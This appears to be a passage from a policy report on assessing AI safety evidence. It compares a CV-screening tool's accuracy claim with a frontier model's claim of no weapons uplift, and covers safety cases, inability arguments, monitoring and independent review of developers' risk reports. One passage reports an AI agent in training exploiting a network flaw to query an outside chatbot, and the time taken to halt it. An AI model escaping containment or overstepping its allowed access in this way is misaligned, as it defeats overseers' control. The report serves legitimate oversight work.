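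The developer's safeguards can also affect the tool's accuracy. When Claude Fable 5 was launched, its classifiers passed most biology questions to a less capable model. Suppose a drug company screens CVs with a tool built on such a model, and 30 of every 1,000 CVs mention enough virology to trigger the classifier. If the weaker model judges 80 per cent of those CVs correctly and the main model judges 95 per cent of the rest correctly, overall accuracy is still 94.55 per cent, but the tool misjudges virologists four times as often as other applicants. The provider should therefore test the tool with the developer's safeguards on, whereas a developer looking for dangerous abilities should test the model with them off.

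The tool is almost useless to someone who wants a weapon, because it answers only "meets the requirements" or "does not meet the requirements". This restriction is good evidence about the tool, but it doesn't support a claim about the model, which the developer also sells through a chat window.

### How the claims differ

| | CV tool: at least 90 per cent accurate | Model: no significant help with a known biological weapon |
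|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | an average over a population of applications | a limit that holds for every realistic method |
| Who chooses the inputs | applicants, most of whom ignore the tool's weak points | people searching for a method that works |
| What one counterexample does | adds one error to the count | refutes the claim, if the help is significant and others can repeat it |
| What more testing buys | a narrower interval: about 9 points wide with 100 applications, 3 with 1,000 | a tighter limit for the methods tried, but little about untried ones |
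| When the evidence expires | when the tool, the model underneath or the applicants change | when the model changes or someone finds a better method |
| What follows if evidence is missing | the provider may not sell the tool, once the duties apply | under Anthropic's 2025 policy, stronger safeguards; under its 2026 policy, mainly a duty to explain the risk |
| Who checks | usually the provider; an authority may ask for the file later | the developer, reviewers it chooses and, in the EU, the Commission |

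The two files can go out of date at different times. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the provider's 1,000 results describe a tool that employers no longer use. If someone publishes a better way of prompting the old model, the developer's evidence becomes weaker, but the provider's results still apply because the tool sorts applicants as before. An assessor should therefore check whether each file states what would make it out of date. Blockport reports that OpenAI considers at least every six months whether its EU model reports need updating, but a new method could make a report out of date within a week.

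### One format for both claims

An assessor can compare the files more easily if both are safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- the objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough
- the arguments that it meets them
- the evidence for those arguments
- the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds

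The CV provider's objective could be to reach at least 90 per cent accuracy overall and to find a minimum share of qualified applicants. The provider would argue that its test applications resemble the ones employers receive and that its recruiters' judgments are a fair standard. The evidence would be the test reports, and the provider would define the scope by the types of job, the model version and the largest share of chatbot-written CVs for which the result holds.

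The reviewer assumes a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a provider could not base its case on having followed EN 18286, the quality management standard.

Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective for a frontier model of less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show directly that the model meets this objective. The developer therefore has to argue indirectly, for example from what the model cannot do.

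Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A company writing a safety case may leave out whatever does not fit its argument, and the assessor may not notice. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on how a system could fail.

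Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read arguments from both sides. The developer would argue that its system is safe, outside experts would argue that it is dangerous, and the assessor would decide after hearing them respond to each other. This would work for the CV tool too. Someone acting for rejected applicants could look for groups that the tool misjudges, which the provider has little reason to do once the tool's overall score is high enough.

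### A short inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for an argument that a system cannot cause a catastrophe. For the model in the weapon example, it could go as follows:

1. Expert testers have listed the ways that a person with basic training could use the model, without any safeguards, to make a known biological weapon.
2. Each of those ways requires the person to solve problems like those in the proxy task, which is to work out why cultures of a harmless microbe failed.
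3. The model fails the proxy task, even after the testers train it on experts' worked examples.
4. That training would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will still fail after a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding.
6. The testers are about as good as any realistic attacker at finding ways to use the model. **This is the step most likely to fail.**

If all six claims are true, the developer can conclude that the model will not give such a person significant help during that year. The time limit follows a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

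The sixth claim is the weakest because it compares the testers with attackers. The developer can write more proxy tasks or train the model for longer, but it cannot observe what attackers will try. Clymer and colleagues say that testers will inevitably miss some approaches and probably will not find the best scaffolding. Missing an approach also undermines the second claim, because that approach might not require the proxy task.

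An assessor can use rough probabilities to decide what further evidence to ask for. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the first five claims and 70 per cent confident in the sixth, and treats the doubts as independent. Confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95⁵ × 0.7, or about 54 per cent. If more trials raised confidence in the third claim to 99 per cent, the total would rise only to 56 per cent. If a second, independent team of experts searched for new methods and found none, raising confidence in the sixth claim to 85 per cent, the total would rise to 66 per cent. The assessor should therefore ask for the second team before more trials.

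Developers may spend too little effort on this question. In Anthropic's August Risk Report, the eight claims about misalignment take up about 38 pages. About nine of those pages cover the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and about two cover the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but an assessor with limited time might start with the claim about threat modeling.

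Clymer and colleagues think that developers can already argue that a system lacks dangerous abilities, and that this argument can be strong, but that it will not work for much more capable systems. An AI that could do half of the thinking work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities. Developers would then need other arguments, such as that controls would stop the system or that it behaves well even when it could do harm. Anthropic's argument about known weapons already depends on safeguards.

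### Safety cases at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the company was already putting its guidelines into practice. According to the article, another employee writes a "dissent report" identifying weaknesses in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has to start its plan for pausing all affected training.

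OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, a 2026 article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before staff start using the model in their ordinary work, and again before public release. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

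A dissent report is a lower-effort version of the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend. It should catch careless reasoning, but its author works for the company whose model is under review. An outside author would be freer to conclude that the company should not release the model.

An incident in September shows how carefully an assessor has to read a safety case. According to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

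The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay probably came before that. If OpenAI gave only this figure in a safety case, an assessor might wrongly think it could stop any escape in under a minute. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should save much more time. The assessor should ask for the time from the start of an escape to the end of the model's output, measured in drills the monitoring staff did not expect.

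### Access to check the CV tool

Most providers of hiring tools assess their own evidence, but an outsider who can run the tool needs little else to expose a badly wrong accuracy figure. Suppose a national authority collects 200 fresh applications, has its own recruiters judge them, and finds that the tool gets 170 right, or 85 per cent. The provider's figure was 95 per cent on 1,000 applications. If both samples came from the same population, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 1,000.

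The authority would then need the provider's original applications and answer key to find out why the results differ. The provider may have tested the wrong kinds of job, or its recruiters may have used a different standard. None of this requires access to the model's weights or the developer's staff.

### Access to check the model

For a claim about dangerous abilities, the access that a reviewer needs depends on the fault:

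- To find a missing threat, the reviewer needs the developer's full list of threats and expert knowledge of the subject, but may not need the model.
- To find weak elicitation, the reviewer needs a version of the model that does not refuse, a large computing budget and several weeks.
- To find a faulty test, the reviewer needs complete records of the runs, because a summary of scores would not show that a tool had crashed.
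- To find an overstated conclusion, the reviewer needs the evidence and internal analysis that the developer did not publish.

Two recent reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report had very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its claims but could not check most of those claims against other records. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing.

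Anthropic supplied the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but added in the private version of the report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Doubling the speed of progress is part of the company's threshold, so the missing sentence concerned the question that the public report was supposed to answer. This is the clearest evidence so far that a reviewer with only public documents can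 fail to notice that a conclusion is weak.

Even after a review with high access, the public may have to take the result on trust. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep it from competitors, but nobody else can check how METR weighed it. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Every reviewer should insist on this right, because readers might otherwise assume they had seen all the important evidence.

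### Reviewers chosen by the developer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If SecureBio sees the unpublished evidence on weapons, it could provide the independent assessment that outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found missing.

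Anthropic rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, who are related to its staff or in a relationship with them, or whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. These are good rules, but Anthropic still chooses whom to invite, so a reviewer who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient.

The policy's formal review can also finish too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, and reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board considers a report.

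METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR has measured, the length of task that leading models could handle would have doubled in the meantime. Reviewers who work inside a company could shorten this delay by examining evidence as staff produce it.

The August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Because the assessment is about whether models like Claude might be hiding something, an assessor who takes that possibility seriously can't give much weight to Claude's approval. A model can still read a long report quickly and may well find mistakes in it.

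### The Commission's power to evaluate

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to examine general-purpose models on its own initiative. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web adds that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

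Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's usual programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

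If the AI Office tests the version that customers use, it will mostly learn how well the safeguards work. To check a claim that a model lacks a capability, it should ask for the version with the fewest safeguards and the records of the developer's own tests.

The AI Office also needs people who can do this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until it has them, the office would do best to appoint experienced outside evaluators. They would work for the regulator instead of the developer, and the developer could not refuse them access.

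### Questions that expose a weak file

For the CV tool, an assessor should ask:

- Which applications did the provider test, and how do they differ from the ones this employer receives?
- How many versions did the provider try on the same applications before it chose this one?
- Who decided which answers were correct, and has anyone checked their judgments against how people performed in the job?
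- How accurate is the tool for the smallest group that the employer cares about, and how wide is the interval?
- Did the provider leave out applications that the model refused to judge or passed to a weaker model?
- Which version of the model did the provider test, and how will it find out when the developer changes that version?

For the model, the questions are different:

- What test result would have led the developer to conclude that the model had the capability, and did it write this down before testing?
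- Has the same test ever detected the capability in a model known to have it?
- What skills, time, computing power and access did the testers have, and which realistic attackers have more?
- Who outside the company tried to find a way of making the weapon that avoids every proxy task?
- Which conclusions depend on evidence that the developer redacted, and who has seen that evidence?
- What discovery would make the developer withdraw its claim, and who is looking for it?
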